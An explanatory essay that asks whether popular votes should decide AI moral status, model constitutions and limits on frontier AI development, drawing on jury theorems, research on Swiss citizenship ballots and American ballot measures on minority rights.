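# Should popular votes decide AI moral status and limits on AI development?

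## What would be voted on, and how to judge a popular vote

In a popular vote, the electorate decides a question directly instead of leaving it to elected representatives, judges or officials. Swiss voters decide several national questions in most years, Irish voters must approve every change to their constitution, and about half the American states let citizens put laws on the ballot. Some writers now want popular votes on questions about artificial intelligence, most of which AI companies currently decide themselves. They raise three very different questions. The first is whether AI systems have moral status, meaning interests that count morally for their own sake. The second is what should go in a model constitution, the written principles that a developer trains an AI model to follow. The third is whether the law should limit frontier development by capping, pausing or banning the building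 of AI systems beyond a given level of capability.

In November 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He went on to recommend regulation, which would be decided by legislatures and agencies, and did not propose a popular vote.

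In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes". The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that any such process would have to start with whether to build the technology at all. He asked whether any public would agree, in a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum", to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. He is sure that no public would have voted for the project as it stands. Days later Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, based a headline on the "No one" answer for the conservative site Townhall. Much of the disagreement is about which process counts as democratic. Amodei has spoken of joint oversight by a combination of elected governments, while Lovely wants the public to be asked directly.

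### Facts, values and bargains

Whether a popular vote makes sense depends on what exactly is on the ballot. Questions about AI moral status and limits on AI development each involve factual claims, value judgements, and bargaining over who gains and who loses. A majority can strike a bargain and has a fair claim to settle a value judgement for a community, but its vote doesn't determine whether a factual claim is true.

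For moral status, the factual question is whether a given system can feel or want anything. Mises Wire's *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights*, an essay from a free-market institute, explains well why this is hard to answer. People infer one another's inner lives from shared biology and behaviour, but with an AI system they have only the behaviour, and designers have commercial reasons to make it look like feeling. The factual question may therefore stay open indefinitely. The value judgement is about which inner features matter (suffering, self-awareness, rationality) and how to weigh two possible mistakes. People might treat something that can suffer as property, or they might give legal protections and court time to something with no inner life. No laboratory result could settle how many mistakes of one kind are worth risking to avoid one of the other. As for the bargain, the essay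 points to developers and advocacy groups, who would collect most of the gains from favourable rules on AI companions, while the costs would be spread thinly across taxpayers.

Legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, is separate from moral status. Companies have legal personhood, though people don't generally think companies can suffer. A legislature might grant it to an AI system to sort out liability, or refuse it to a system that does have moral status. A ballot question that combined the two would prevent voters from answering each separately.

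Model constitutions mostly involve value judgements, such as whether a model should try to change a user's mind or help with something legal that many people find repugnant. The factual part is an engineering question about how training a model on a given sentence changes its behaviour, and voters cannot answer that from the wording. A constitution also involves bargaining, because paying customers, governments and the developer want different things from the same model. Amodei has raised the idea of representative governments having input into the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model, but according to Lovely he added that he would not do it today because legislatures are too slow.

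Limits on frontier development involve the most disputed facts. A voter would need some view of how dangerous more capable systems would be, whether anyone could verify a cap, and whether developers abroad would carry on regardless. Amodei himself said "We need to slow down" in a September 2026 interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but his forecasts are contested. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), from a libertarian magazine, found very little evidence for his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. How much danger to accept in exchange for, say, faster medical progress is a value judgement. The bargain is about who bears the burden, and here the experts who warn of danger are also interested parties. Reason argued that regulation would help Anthropic and other rich incumbents by shutting out firms that could not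 afford to comply. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, similarly saw Anthropic's warning of an AI-run cyberattack as an attempt to get freely available models regulated out of existence. Voters would therefore be judging both the risk and the motives of the people describing it.

### Kinds of popular vote

A referendum is a popular vote on a law or question that a government or legislature puts to the people, or on a law already passed that citizens demand a vote on. An initiative is a popular vote on a proposal that citizens draft and place on the ballot by collecting signatures. The difference matters for Lovely's complaint that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. Whoever writes the question has considerable power over the answer, and only an initiative lets people outside government and industry write it.

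Switzerland uses a simple majority for some votes and a double majority for others. Citizens who oppose a new federal law can force a vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and a simple majority of those voting decides whether the law stands. An initiative to change the constitution needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months, and must then win a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the member states of the federation. The cantons have 23 votes in total (six cantons have half a vote each), so a proposal needs 12. In November 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for abuses by their foreign subsidiaries won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. The rule protects small rural cantons from being outvoted by large urban ones. A worldwide vote on frontier AI development would also require a choice between counting people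 and counting countries, and India and Luxembourg would probably disagree on it because their populations differ so much.

Some countries require a quorum, a minimum turnout or share of the electorate, for a popular vote to count. In Italy, a vote can repeal a law only if more than half of eligible voters turn out. In June 2025 only about 30% did so for a set of proposals that included a shorter wait for citizenship, and all of them failed. A quorum stops a small, keen minority from deciding for everybody. But it also makes it easier for opponents to block a proposal, because they can stay home along with the people who don't care about it.

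Popular votes also differ in how binding they are. The British vote of 2016 on leaving the European Union was legally advisory, although politicians treated it as binding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale of how much power the public has, using rules on AI persuasion as the example. At the lowest level, a company writes the rules alone. At the second, a public process advises the company. At the third, the public's rules take effect unless the company vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance, and at the fourth the company has no veto. At the fifth, an agreed event automatically starts a binding process, and at the highest the public process also decides when and how such processes run. A Swiss initiative sits near the top, since enough signatures force a binding vote even if the government objects. The United States has no legal procedure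 for a national popular vote, so Lovely's question to the American public is unlikely to reach a ballot soon. Even a Swiss initiative usually takes several years from first signature to ballot, and on Amodei's forecasts very powerful AI could arrive well before that.

### Legitimacy

A popular vote can be criticized because the wrong people decided or because they decided wrongly. The first criticism concerns legitimacy, which is whether the people a decision binds or affects have good reason to accept how it was made, even if they dislike the result. People who lose a fair election, for example, usually have reason to go along with the winner.

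Ovadya and colleagues list the usual justifications for democracy, which are that it makes the use of power legitimate, that it respects people's equality and protects them from domination, and that it may draw on more knowledge than a few rulers have. A popular vote looks strong on the first two, at least among the people who take part, because everyone has one vote and no chief executive has decided for them.

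The difficulty is that a popular vote can affect people who have no vote in it. When Swiss municipalities voted on whether individual foreigners should become citizens, the applicants had no vote. Many political theorists defend the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. The principle explains what is wrong with a town voting to send its sewage to the village downstream. It reaches very far when applied to frontier AI, because an American vote to allow or forbid a dangerous system would affect people in Kenya and Japan, and people not yet born.

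The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote is hard to apply strictly. A ballot cannot settle who belongs to the electorate, because that ballot would need an electorate too. Nor can officials list the people affected, since the list depends on the outcome. A country's vote to build something that could escape control gives everyone on earth a stake in the decision, whereas a vote against building it may mainly affect the country's own firms and workers. Counting everyone whom any possible outcome might affect would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. States therefore tend to use a narrower rule, giving the vote to the citizens who must obey the law. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, tries to overcome the limits of national electorates with a citizens' assembly chosen by lot from all of humanity.

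The circularity is worse when the vote is about moral status. The all-affected principle gives AI systems a claim to a say, or at least to someone who speaks for them, only if they have interests that count, so whoever draws up the electoral roll has already answered the question on the ballot. This circularity does not make a vote among humans illegitimate, since somebody has to decide, and parliaments and courts are also made up of humans. But the usual reason for accepting defeat is that one had an equal chance to prevail, and that reason does not apply to a being that never had a vote.

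The standard protection for such outsiders is to put some rights beyond the reach of majorities. In many countries courts can strike down unconstitutional decisions through judicial review, and the Swiss parliament must invalidate any initiative that breaches the most basic norms of international law, such as the ban on torture. These protections work well for people the law already recognises as having rights, but they are much less useful when the dispute is over who counts as a rights holder. According to Mises Wire, courts are also probably not equipped to judge a contested philosophy of mind.

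### Reliability

People who say voters decided wrongly are questioning the reliability of the vote, meaning how often the procedure reaches the answer that the evidence or sound moral reasoning supports. Reliability is clearest for the factual part of a question. It applies to value judgements only if some of them are better than others, and hardly at all to a bargain, where "correct" may just mean acceptable to the parties.

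The best-known argument that large electorates are reliable comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem covers majority decisions between two options and makes assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. In its simplest form, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's error makes no other voter's error more likely. Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of being right. Among 1,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is about 510 or 511, roughly ten more than the 501 needed. The typical chance fluctuation is about 16 votes, so the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters, the expected lead is about 100 votes and the typical fluctuation is only 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The lead grows in proportion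 to the number of voters, while the fluctuation grows only with the square root of that number.

By the same arithmetic, if each of 10,001 voters has a 49% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A larger electorate would be even more likely to be wrong.

Independence is the less plausible of the two assumptions. Suppose the public hears a fair account of six questions in ten, and each voter is right on those 55% of the time. On the other four, a false story circulates and each voter is right only 45% of the time. The average voter is still right 51% of the time, but a large electorate gets nearly all the fairly reported questions right and nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy therefore stays at about 60%, however many more people vote.

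| Number of voters | Majority right: each voter 51%, independent | Majority right: each voter 49%, independent | Majority right: 51% on average, shared misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% | 57% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% | 60% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

In *Jury theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but trace the separate result that huge groups are practically infallible to premises that nobody can justify. The last column of the table is consistent with the first claim and rules out the second. Dietrich and Spiekermann also see a basic tension between independence and competence, which the example illustrates. If we consider only questions with the same false story in circulation, the voters' errors are independent again, but every voter is less likely to be right than a coin flip.

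Voters' judgments might be less independent in a vote on AI than in most votes. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (David Altman, 2026) describes political groups using AI to draft initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. If millions of people also ask the same few chatbots about a ballot measure, they will tend to make the same errors. If the measure would limit frontier AI, the makers of those chatbots would also have a direct stake in the result.

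Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, challenges the competence assumption. *The myth of the rational voter* (Caplan, 2007) starts from how little one vote can do. Even if a million other people voted by tossing fair coins, a single extra vote would break a tie only about once in 1,250 elections, and if the electorate leaned clearly to one side, the chance would be close to zero. A voter therefore loses nothing by voting on a false but comforting belief, whereas a shopkeeper with false beliefs about prices loses money. Caplan calls the resulting behaviour rational irrationality. This goes further than saying that voters don't bother to inform themselves. Errors from ignorance alone might cancel out, but Caplan thinks voters' errors lean the same way. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Caplan observes that economics students tend to arrive with the same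 misconceptions and to resist correction.

One of the biases on Caplan's list is that the public undervalues saving labour. Lovely predicts that no public would vote to build a machine meant to replace its work, and takes that expected "no" as the people's verdict. Caplan would presumably attribute part of it to error, but it isn't obvious that he would be right. He measures error against the opinion of economists, which is based on technologies that replaced some jobs and created others, whereas Amodei describes AI as a general substitute for human labour.

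It also doesn't follow that someone else should decide. The reviewer of *The Myth of the Rational Voter* at the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, accepts much of Caplan's diagnosis but doubts his suggestion to give experts more power. If nine experts were each right 70% of the time, independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, well ahead of the misinformed electorate in the table. But experts read the same journals and sometimes share employers, so their errors can coincide too. Showing which body does better requires comparing the popular vote with what a legislature, a court or an expert panel actually did on the same question.

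Caplan's argument also applies more strongly to votes on AI moral status than to votes on limits to AI development. A country that votes for a foolish limit on frontier development, or foolishly votes one down, will live with the consequences, so the electorate as a whole has some reason to learn from its mistakes even if no single voter does. If it wrongly denies moral status to systems that can suffer, the harm falls on those systems, and the voters may never find out.

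## Swiss votes on citizenship for individual foreigners

Until 2003, some Swiss towns decided foreign residents' citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet about each applicant and voted for or against that person. In other towns, elected councillors decided. Court rulings and subsequent laws then moved about 600 municipalities from popular votes to councils, which lets researchers compare how voters and politicians in the same place treated the same minority. Most research on popular votes and minorities counts how often minorities win or lose, which does not show what a legislature would have decided.

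### How municipalities decided

A Swiss citizen belongs to a municipality, a canton and the Confederation, and the municipality has the decisive say on ordinary applications for citizenship. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, describe the process during the years they studied, 1991 to 2009. Applicants needed at least 12 years of residence. Federal and cantonal authorities ran background checks, and municipal officials interviewed applicants about language, integration and finances before the municipality held its final vote. The process usually took three to five years. Successful applicants gained the right to vote and to stay in Switzerland permanently.

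In the early 1990s about 79% of municipalities made the final decision on citizenship applications by popular vote. Most voted at a municipal assembly open to all voters, usually by a show of hands. A few dozen towns used secret ballots instead. In about 20% of municipalities an elected council or local parliament decided, and in about 1% an appointed commission did, typically a mix of local politicians and ordinary residents.

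### The Federal Court's rulings

In March 2000 the voters of Emmen, a suburb of Lucerne, decided on 23 applications covering 56 people. They accepted all four applications from Italians and refused all 16 by people from the former Yugoslavia. They also refused a Turkish family, a Hungarian and a Polish-Dutch family. Some of the refused applicants took the case to Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Court (Bundesgericht), which decided it in July 2003 (*129 I 217*).

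The judges looked for an explanation other than origin. The Italians had lived in Switzerland longer on average, but voters accepted one who had lived there since his birth in 1980 and refused two applicants from the former Yugoslavia born in Lucerne in 1979 and 1981. They also refused the Hungarian, who had lived in the country longer than anyone else on the ballot. Jobs, incomes and family circumstances didn't distinguish accepted applicants from refused ones either. Before the vote, a committee "for the preservation of the Swiss race" had circulated a leaflet urging people to vote against Yugoslavs. The judges accepted that most voters might not share the committee's views, but took the leaflet as a sign of prejudice in the town. Given this and the clear result, they concluded that prejudice had played a decisive part.

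The cantonal government had defended the result by arguing that voters are free to vote as they wish, and that this freedom comes first unless someone proves discrimination beyond any doubt. The court rejected this argument. It held that voters who decide on citizenship act as an organ of the municipality, so the constitution's ban on discrimination binds them as it binds officials, and that nobody has a right to have an unlawful result enforced. It also held that a municipality must give refused applicants reasons, which a secret ballot cannot provide.

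On the same day, in *129 I 232* (2003), the Bundesgericht ruled against an initiative by the Swiss People's Party, the country's main anti-immigration party, to introduce ballot-box votes on citizenship in the city of Zurich. According to the political chronicle Année Politique Suisse, Zurich's authorities had objected that voters could hardly judge hundreds of applications a year and would need personal details that applicants are entitled to keep private. The court accepted the privacy objection and also cited the duty to give reasons. According to Zeller (2003), in *Kein rechtsfreier Raum bei Einbürgerungen*, the judges objected to votes that directly decide a particular person's legal position, but not to referendums on laws that potentially affect all citizens equally.

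Municipal assemblies were a harder case, because people speak at them and a refusal can therefore come with reasons. In the Bundesgericht's *130 I 140* (2004), a dispute over the canton of Schwyz's provisional rules, the court, which had ended the secret ballots, tolerated assembly votes for the time being. Several cantons then went further. Bern, Vaud and Zurich passed laws in 2005 that, according to Hainmueller and Hangartner, required councils to decide. The municipalities did not choose the change or its date, which matters for the comparison. "This change was forced upon us from above," one municipal secretary told the researchers.

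### What voters in secret ballots rewarded

Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, had already examined the secret ballots. They visited 44 municipalities and copied the leaflets and vote counts for 2,429 applications between 1970 and 2003. A leaflet typically gave the applicant's age, family, country of origin, years in Switzerland, schooling and job, along with the officials' assessment of language and integration. Because the researchers could read what the voters had read, they could compare applicants whose leaflets differed in only one characteristic.

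On average, 37% of voters opposed an application, and voters refused about 24% of applications. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the share of "no" votes, with everything else on the leaflet held constant.

| Characteristic on the leaflet | Change in "no" share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia, compared with northern or western Europe | +14.6 |
| From Turkey, compared with northern or western Europe | +13.3 |
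| From southern Europe, compared with northern or western Europe | −1.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Had been unemployed | +5.6 |
| Highly skilled job, compared with a low-skilled one | −2.6 |
| Born in Switzerland | −2.1 |
| Ten more years in Switzerland | −1.7 |
| Excellent German, compared with sufficient German | −1.1 (not statistically significant) |
| "Indistinguishable" from a Swiss citizen | −3.1 |

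An applicant from the former Yugoslavia would have needed more than 80 extra years of residence to cancel out the effect of origin. Being from there or from Turkey also raised the chance of refusal by about 30 percentage points. The law told municipalities to look at integration and language, yet perfect command of the local dialect earned no significant advantage. (Insufficient German did seem to cost a lot, about 20 points, but only six applicants fell into that group.)

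The penalty for applicants from the former Yugoslavia differed little between smaller municipalities (13.4 points) and larger ones (15.6 points). This suggests that it didn't come mainly from voters knowing things about applicants that the leaflet left out. Gossip could reach much of the electorate in a small town, but most voters in a large one would have only the leaflet, so private knowledge should have made the penalty differ more.

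Part of the penalty for origin may have come from guesswork rather than dislike. Voters may have assumed that Turkish or Yugoslav applicants were less integrated on average, since a short leaflet told them little about each person. If so, high skills should have helped these applicants more than Germans or Austrians, and they did, cutting the "no" share by about five points for Turks and Yugoslavs and making no difference for applicants from northern and western Europe. But highly skilled Turks and Yugoslavs still faced seven or eight points more opposition than comparable applicants from richer countries. The penalty also rose with local hostility to immigration, measured by an earlier federal vote, from about 3–10 points in the least hostile towns to 20–30 in the most hostile. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute roughly 40% of the penalty to guesswork and 60% to dislike. Under either explanation,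 the voters' errors leaned in the same direction, so a larger electorate would not have corrected them.

People gave pollsters quite a different picture from the ballots. In a 2008 survey, 88% of Swiss voters agreed that naturalisation should be free of discrimination by origin. The survey covered the whole country and the ballots only 44 municipalities, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between populations. But those municipalities had been slightly less supportive of anti-immigration proposals than the rest of the country, so they were probably not unusually hostile.

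### Before and after the switch

The secret ballots don't show what councillors would have decided. To compare voters with councillors, Hainmueller and Hangartner surveyed the head secretaries of all Swiss municipalities and built yearly records for about 1,400 municipalities. They measured the naturalisation rate, which is the number of ordinary naturalisations in a year divided by the number of eligible foreigners living in the municipality.

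They then compared each municipality with itself before and after the switch, and subtracted any nationwide change in the same year. A town's size, language or political history cannot explain the result, because these barely changed between the two periods. Nor can a national wave of immigration, because it would also have affected towns that did not switch that year.

Under popular votes, the average naturalisation rate was 2.00% a year, or 20 new citizens for every 1,000 eligible foreigners. Switching to a council raised the rate by an estimated 1.22 percentage points, to about 32 per 1,000. This is an increase of about 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 79%. In the German-speaking region, where most of the switches happened, the increase was about 78%. Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that without the change, about 12,000 fewer people would have become citizens over the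 last five years of the study.

Because the procedure was slow, decisions in the first few years are unlikely to reflect better applicants coming forward in expectation of a fairer hearing. Someone whose application was decided in early 2006 had normally applied between 2001 and 2003, mostly before the court had ruled. Two applicants with similar qualifications in the same town could therefore have their applications decided by different bodies merely because one had applied a few months earlier.

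The researchers also looked for an "effect" in places where there should not have been one:

- In each of the five years before the switch, naturalisation rates in the municipalities that later changed showed no significant departure from the trend elsewhere.
- Foreigners married to Swiss citizens could use a separate track, in which a federal office decided and the municipality had no role. Their naturalisation rate did not move when the municipality switched.
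- Municipalities that kept their old method saw no unusual rise around the time of the rulings.

Later statistical work has made the result look firmer. When towns switch in different years and the effect grows over time, the standard method can mislead because it partly compares late switchers with towns that have already changed. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) avoids this by using only data from periods of popular voting to predict what each switching town would have done without the change. In a sample of 1,211 municipalities, the estimated rise was 1.77 points, compared with 1.34 under the standard method. The placebo test found no sign of a problem. A stricter check on the years before the switch detected a small deviation, which the method's developers attribute to the check's sensitivity in large samples.

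The 61% is a rise in passports granted, though, and refusals at the final vote probably explain only part of it. In the secret-ballot towns, voters refused about 24% of applications. If councils had refused nobody, naturalisations there would have risen by about a third (1 divided by 0.76 is 1.32), but the estimated rise was 80%. The refusal rate covers a longer period than the 80% estimate, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Officials may have been holding back or discouraging applicants they expected voters to reject, or councils may also have worked through a backlog. Hainmueller and Hangartner reject the backlog explanation because the increase kept growing for three years after the switch, reaching 115% to 130%. But an application takes three to five years, so three years may be too short to rule out a backlog.

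### Why councils approved more people

Hainmueller and Hangartner favour an explanation they call legal accountability. Voters can reject an applicant without giving a reason, but a council must state its grounds, which the applicant can challenge in court. Even if councillors dislike Turks as much as voters do, a municipality cannot defend a refusal on that ground on appeal.

The researchers considered other explanations. Councillors might have known more about the applicants, but voters had also received detailed leaflets or questioned applicants in person at the assembly. Councillors might also have been more tolerant than voters. The researchers had no direct data on councillors' views, but the People's Party's share of council seats closely tracked its share of the local vote, which suggests that councils were not very different from their electorates.

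The pattern of the gains is also consistent with legal accountability as the cause. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most, while southern Europeans, who had faced little hostility, gained little or nothing. The switch made almost no difference in municipalities with few People's Party voters and a large difference in the party's strongholds. If councillors were more tolerant than voters by about the same margin everywhere, the gains should have been more evenly spread. When the researchers asked secretaries why more people were getting passports, 25 of the 37 who discussed reasons cited the council's duty to justify a refusal.

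Hainmueller and Hangartner also studied successful appeals, which remind decision-makers that judges can review their decisions. Councils in the cantons of Bern and Zurich that had seen a high share of successful appeals in one year naturalised people at a rate about 2.4 percentage points higher the next year, a rise of roughly 40% on the average of 6.15%. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, so councillors were probably not just trying to avoid lawsuits. Successful appeals made no detectable difference in municipalities still using popular votes, but this evidence is weak. It comes from only 79 yearly observations in 35 municipalities, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for councils.

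The duty to give reasons may not fully explain why naturalisations rose in municipalities that switched from popular votes to councils. Before 2003 most Swiss lawyers regarded naturalisation as a political act that needed no reasons and that no court could review, as the government explained in a 2006 statement on Fedlex, the federal law portal. Councils that had always decided on citizenship therefore acquired a clear duty to give reasons at the same time as everybody else. If that duty were the whole explanation, they should have become more generous after 2003 too, but municipalities that didn't switch showed no unusual rise. These councils may have long justified their refusals routinely, or something else about a small elected body may matter as well, such as members having to put their names to a refusal.

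### Voters who must give reasons

The SVP-Fraktion, the People's Party group in the parliament of St Gallen, opposed the rulings and called the duty to give reasons grotesque. It argued that nobody has a right to a Swiss passport, so granting one is a political act, and that each municipality should be free to choose who decides on applications and to make those decisions final. The law professor Zimmerli (2003) replied that a ruling on an individual's application is an ordinary administrative act, which must follow the law like any other.

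The argument is partly about whether a refusal can be a mistake. If a community may choose its members as freely as a club does, the low naturalisation rate under ballots was a choice, and the higher rate under councils shows only that councillors chose differently. But Swiss law set standards and banned refusals based on origin. The secret ballots did badly by those standards because language and integration counted for so little. Nobody has scored individual council decisions in the same way, so the higher naturalisation rate doesn't by itself prove that councils applied the criteria well.

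Emmen's voters later chose by two to one to hand citizenship decisions to a commission, and even the local People's Party supported the change, according to Hirter (2005). In 2008 about 64% of voters rejected a national People's Party initiative that would have let municipalities return to secret ballots and removed the right to appeal. So an electorate may treat individuals unfairly when it judges them one at a time and still choose a fair procedure.

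Parliament did not ban popular votes on citizenship. Under the current *Federal Act of 20 June 2014 on Swiss Citizenship*, a municipality's voters may refuse an applicant only if someone has moved the refusal and given reasons for it. Kühne notes in a lecture on the law that the same requirement had been in force since January 2009. In a case from the canton of Obwalden, *Entscheidpublikation OGVE 2014/15 Nr. 46*, the local People's Party moved to refuse an applicant and gave reasons at a municipal assembly in November 2014. The assembly voted in secret at one participant's request. The applicant lost by 53 votes to 44 and appealed to the cantonal government.

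Assemblies of this kind would best test whether voters who must give reasons do as well as councillors, but the 2019 study does not examine them separately. In its comparison, elected politicians replace voters, they must give reasons, and a court can review those reasons. Because all three change together, the study cannot show how much elected office contributes by itself. Comparing councils with appointed commissions, whose members don't face election, might have helped to separate the three. The commissions' naturalisation rate was about half a point higher, but so few municipalities used them that the difference could easily be chance.

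The findings also come from votes on named people. Hainmueller and Hangartner suspect that votes on whole groups would go worse for minorities, because psychologists have found that people judge individuals more kindly than the groups they belong to. The 2008 result is a reason to doubt this, although that ballot was about who decides, not whom to admit. A vote on AI moral status would be a vote on a general rule, so the Federal Court's objection to ballots on individuals would not apply directly. But the court accepted popular votes on laws that might affect every voter alike, and a law about the standing of AI systems would mainly affect the systems themselves, which cannot vote.

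Voters in Emmen also did not have to decide whether the applicants' interests counted morally. They were deciding on membership, for which the law already supplied criteria, so judges could recognise a bad refusal. A council could give reasons for denying moral status to an AI system, but a court would have no such criteria to test them against. Legal accountability also requires someone to bring the case. The refused applicants in Emmen did that themselves, whereas the law would first have to appoint someone to appeal on behalf of an AI system.

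## American ballot measures on minority rights

Voters in the Swiss citizenship ballots judged named people, but most popular votes that affect minorities decide general laws. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether these votes harm minorities, and most of the evidence comes from American states. Donovan and Tolbert (2013), in *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?*, list examples from a century of ballots in which Oklahomans stripped Black citizens of voting rights, Californians barred Asians from owning land, and voters in several states repealed school desegregation.

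This worry predates the ballot initiative. James Madison, who did much to design the US constitution, wanted public opinion to pass through elected representatives before it became law. *Majority Rule* (Lewis 2008) explains how this should help minorities. A bill has to get through committees, usually two chambers, and the governor's office, and its sponsors may have to compromise at each stage. Legislators also have to work together again, so a majority that ignores its minority colleagues on one bill may lose their votes on the next. Voters on a ballot measure decide once, on a text they cannot amend, and don't have to work with each other afterwards.

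### Who wins at the ballot box

Gamble's *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) is the best-known case that popular votes threaten minority rights in practice. It covers more than three decades of initiatives and referendums in five areas: housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three-quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights (78%, according to Lewis), but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

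Lewis reports that Donovan and Bowler (1998) got a different result for gay rights, finding that initiatives against them passed less often than other initiatives in statewide votes. Gamble also counted city votes, which may explain much of the difference. In 1992 only 43% of Oregon's voters supported Measure 9, which would have required the state to discourage homosexuality. *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities* (Donovan, 2013) notes that voters in sixteen Oregon municipalities approved local versions the next year. A count limited to statewide votes would include the defeat but miss the sixteen wins. Campaigners presumably chose towns where they expected to win, but the pattern also fits Madison's view that a small community is more likely than a large one to have a united majority.

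Frey and Goette (1998) found that comparatively few measures restricting minority rights had passed in Switzerland. This is surprising given the citizenship ballots, but Vatter and Danaci (2010), in *Majority tyranny due to popular votes?*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They conclude that whether popular votes protect or harm a minority depends on how well integrated the group is and whether voters see its members as outsiders.

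Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, objected that Gamble's approach covers only measures aimed at minorities, which made up less than 5% of California's initiatives over 30 years, and that measures on taxes, prisons and schools affect minorities too. They used exit polls from 1978 to 2000, with about 195,000 answers on how people had voted on 51 propositions, to measure how often members of each group had voted for the winning side. The table gives results from an earlier version of the work, Hajnal and Louch (2001), *Are There Winners and Losers?*, which covers 45 initiatives.

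| Voters | Chance of being on the winning side: all initiatives | Issues that minority voters called most important | Initiatives focused on minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 48% |
| Black | 59% | 59% | 57% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 32% |

White voters made up about two-thirds of the electorate, so in theory they could have won every vote if they had voted together. They didn't dominate because white and non-white voters usually agreed, and because each group was internally divided. Even Proposition 227, the 1998 measure that dismantled bilingual education, was supported by nearly 40% of Latino voters.

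The first column offers limited reassurance because it gives a vote on park bonds the same weight as a vote on whether a child may attend school. It also covers only people who voted. Proposition 187, which passed in 1994, would have denied public schooling and other services to illegal immigrants. They could not vote, so their loss does not appear in any exit poll. The Latino figure of 32% comes from citizens, who often had relatives or neighbours among the people affected. Nobody could calculate even an indirect figure like this for AI systems.

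### Comparing voters with legislatures

Neither approach shows what a legislature would have done with the same proposals. Gamble's 78% would count strongly against popular votes only if legislatures would have rejected most of those proposals. The proposals that reach a ballot are also unrepresentative, because collecting signatures is expensive and campaigners mostly do it when they think the public is on their side and the legislature is not.

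Legislatures and voters sometimes decide the same question. California's legislature banned racial discrimination in much of the housing market in 1963, and two-thirds of the state's voters repealed the ban in 1964. In 2005 and 2007 the legislature passed bills to allow same-sex marriage, which voters had rejected in 2000 and would reject again in 2008. In both disputes the legislature was more protective of the minority than voters were. But such cases probably make voters look less supportive of minority rights than they are, because opponents of a law have no reason to force a vote they expect to lose.

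More systematic comparisons disagree. Haider-Markel, Querze and Lindaman (2007) found that gay and lesbian Americans lost more often than they won when the public voted on their rights. According to Donovan and Tolbert, however, the same work compared voter initiatives with state legislatures and found that both produced anti-minority results most of the time. Lax and Phillips (2009), who studied how closely state policy follows state opinion, found that direct democracy had no significant effect on gay rights policies.

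In the broadest comparison, Lewis searched the text of bills and ballot measures in all fifty states from 1995 to 2004 and found 600 proposals to restrict gay rights, the use of foreign languages or affirmative action. He then compared the 19 states where citizens can put a law directly on the ballot with the other 31. In those 19 states he counted proposals passed by the legislature or by voters, since the threat of an initiative can change what legislators do.

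| Subject of the proposal | Passed in the 19 direct-initiative states | Passed in the other 31 states |
|---|---|---|
| Gay rights | 31.5% of 111 | 13.0% of 224 |
| Foreign languages | 10.4% of 48 | 8.0% of 100 |
| Affirmative action | 9.8% of 51 | 0% of 66 |
| All | 21.4% of 210 | 9.5% of 390 |

States with and without initiatives both averaged about a dozen proposals, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the gap. A few busy legislatures don't explain it either. New York and New Jersey together considered 54 proposals and passed none, but without them the rate in the last column would still be only about 11%. The language figures are too close to show a clear difference, but Lewis found that direct democracy made restrictions more likely in states with larger foreign-born populations. The journal version, *Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2011), came to the same overall conclusion.

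The comparison is still weaker than the Swiss one because no state changed its procedure during the decade. Lewis therefore could not compare the same voters and politicians before and after a switch. He adjusted for differences such as party control and public ideology, but initiative states may differ from others in ways he did not measure.

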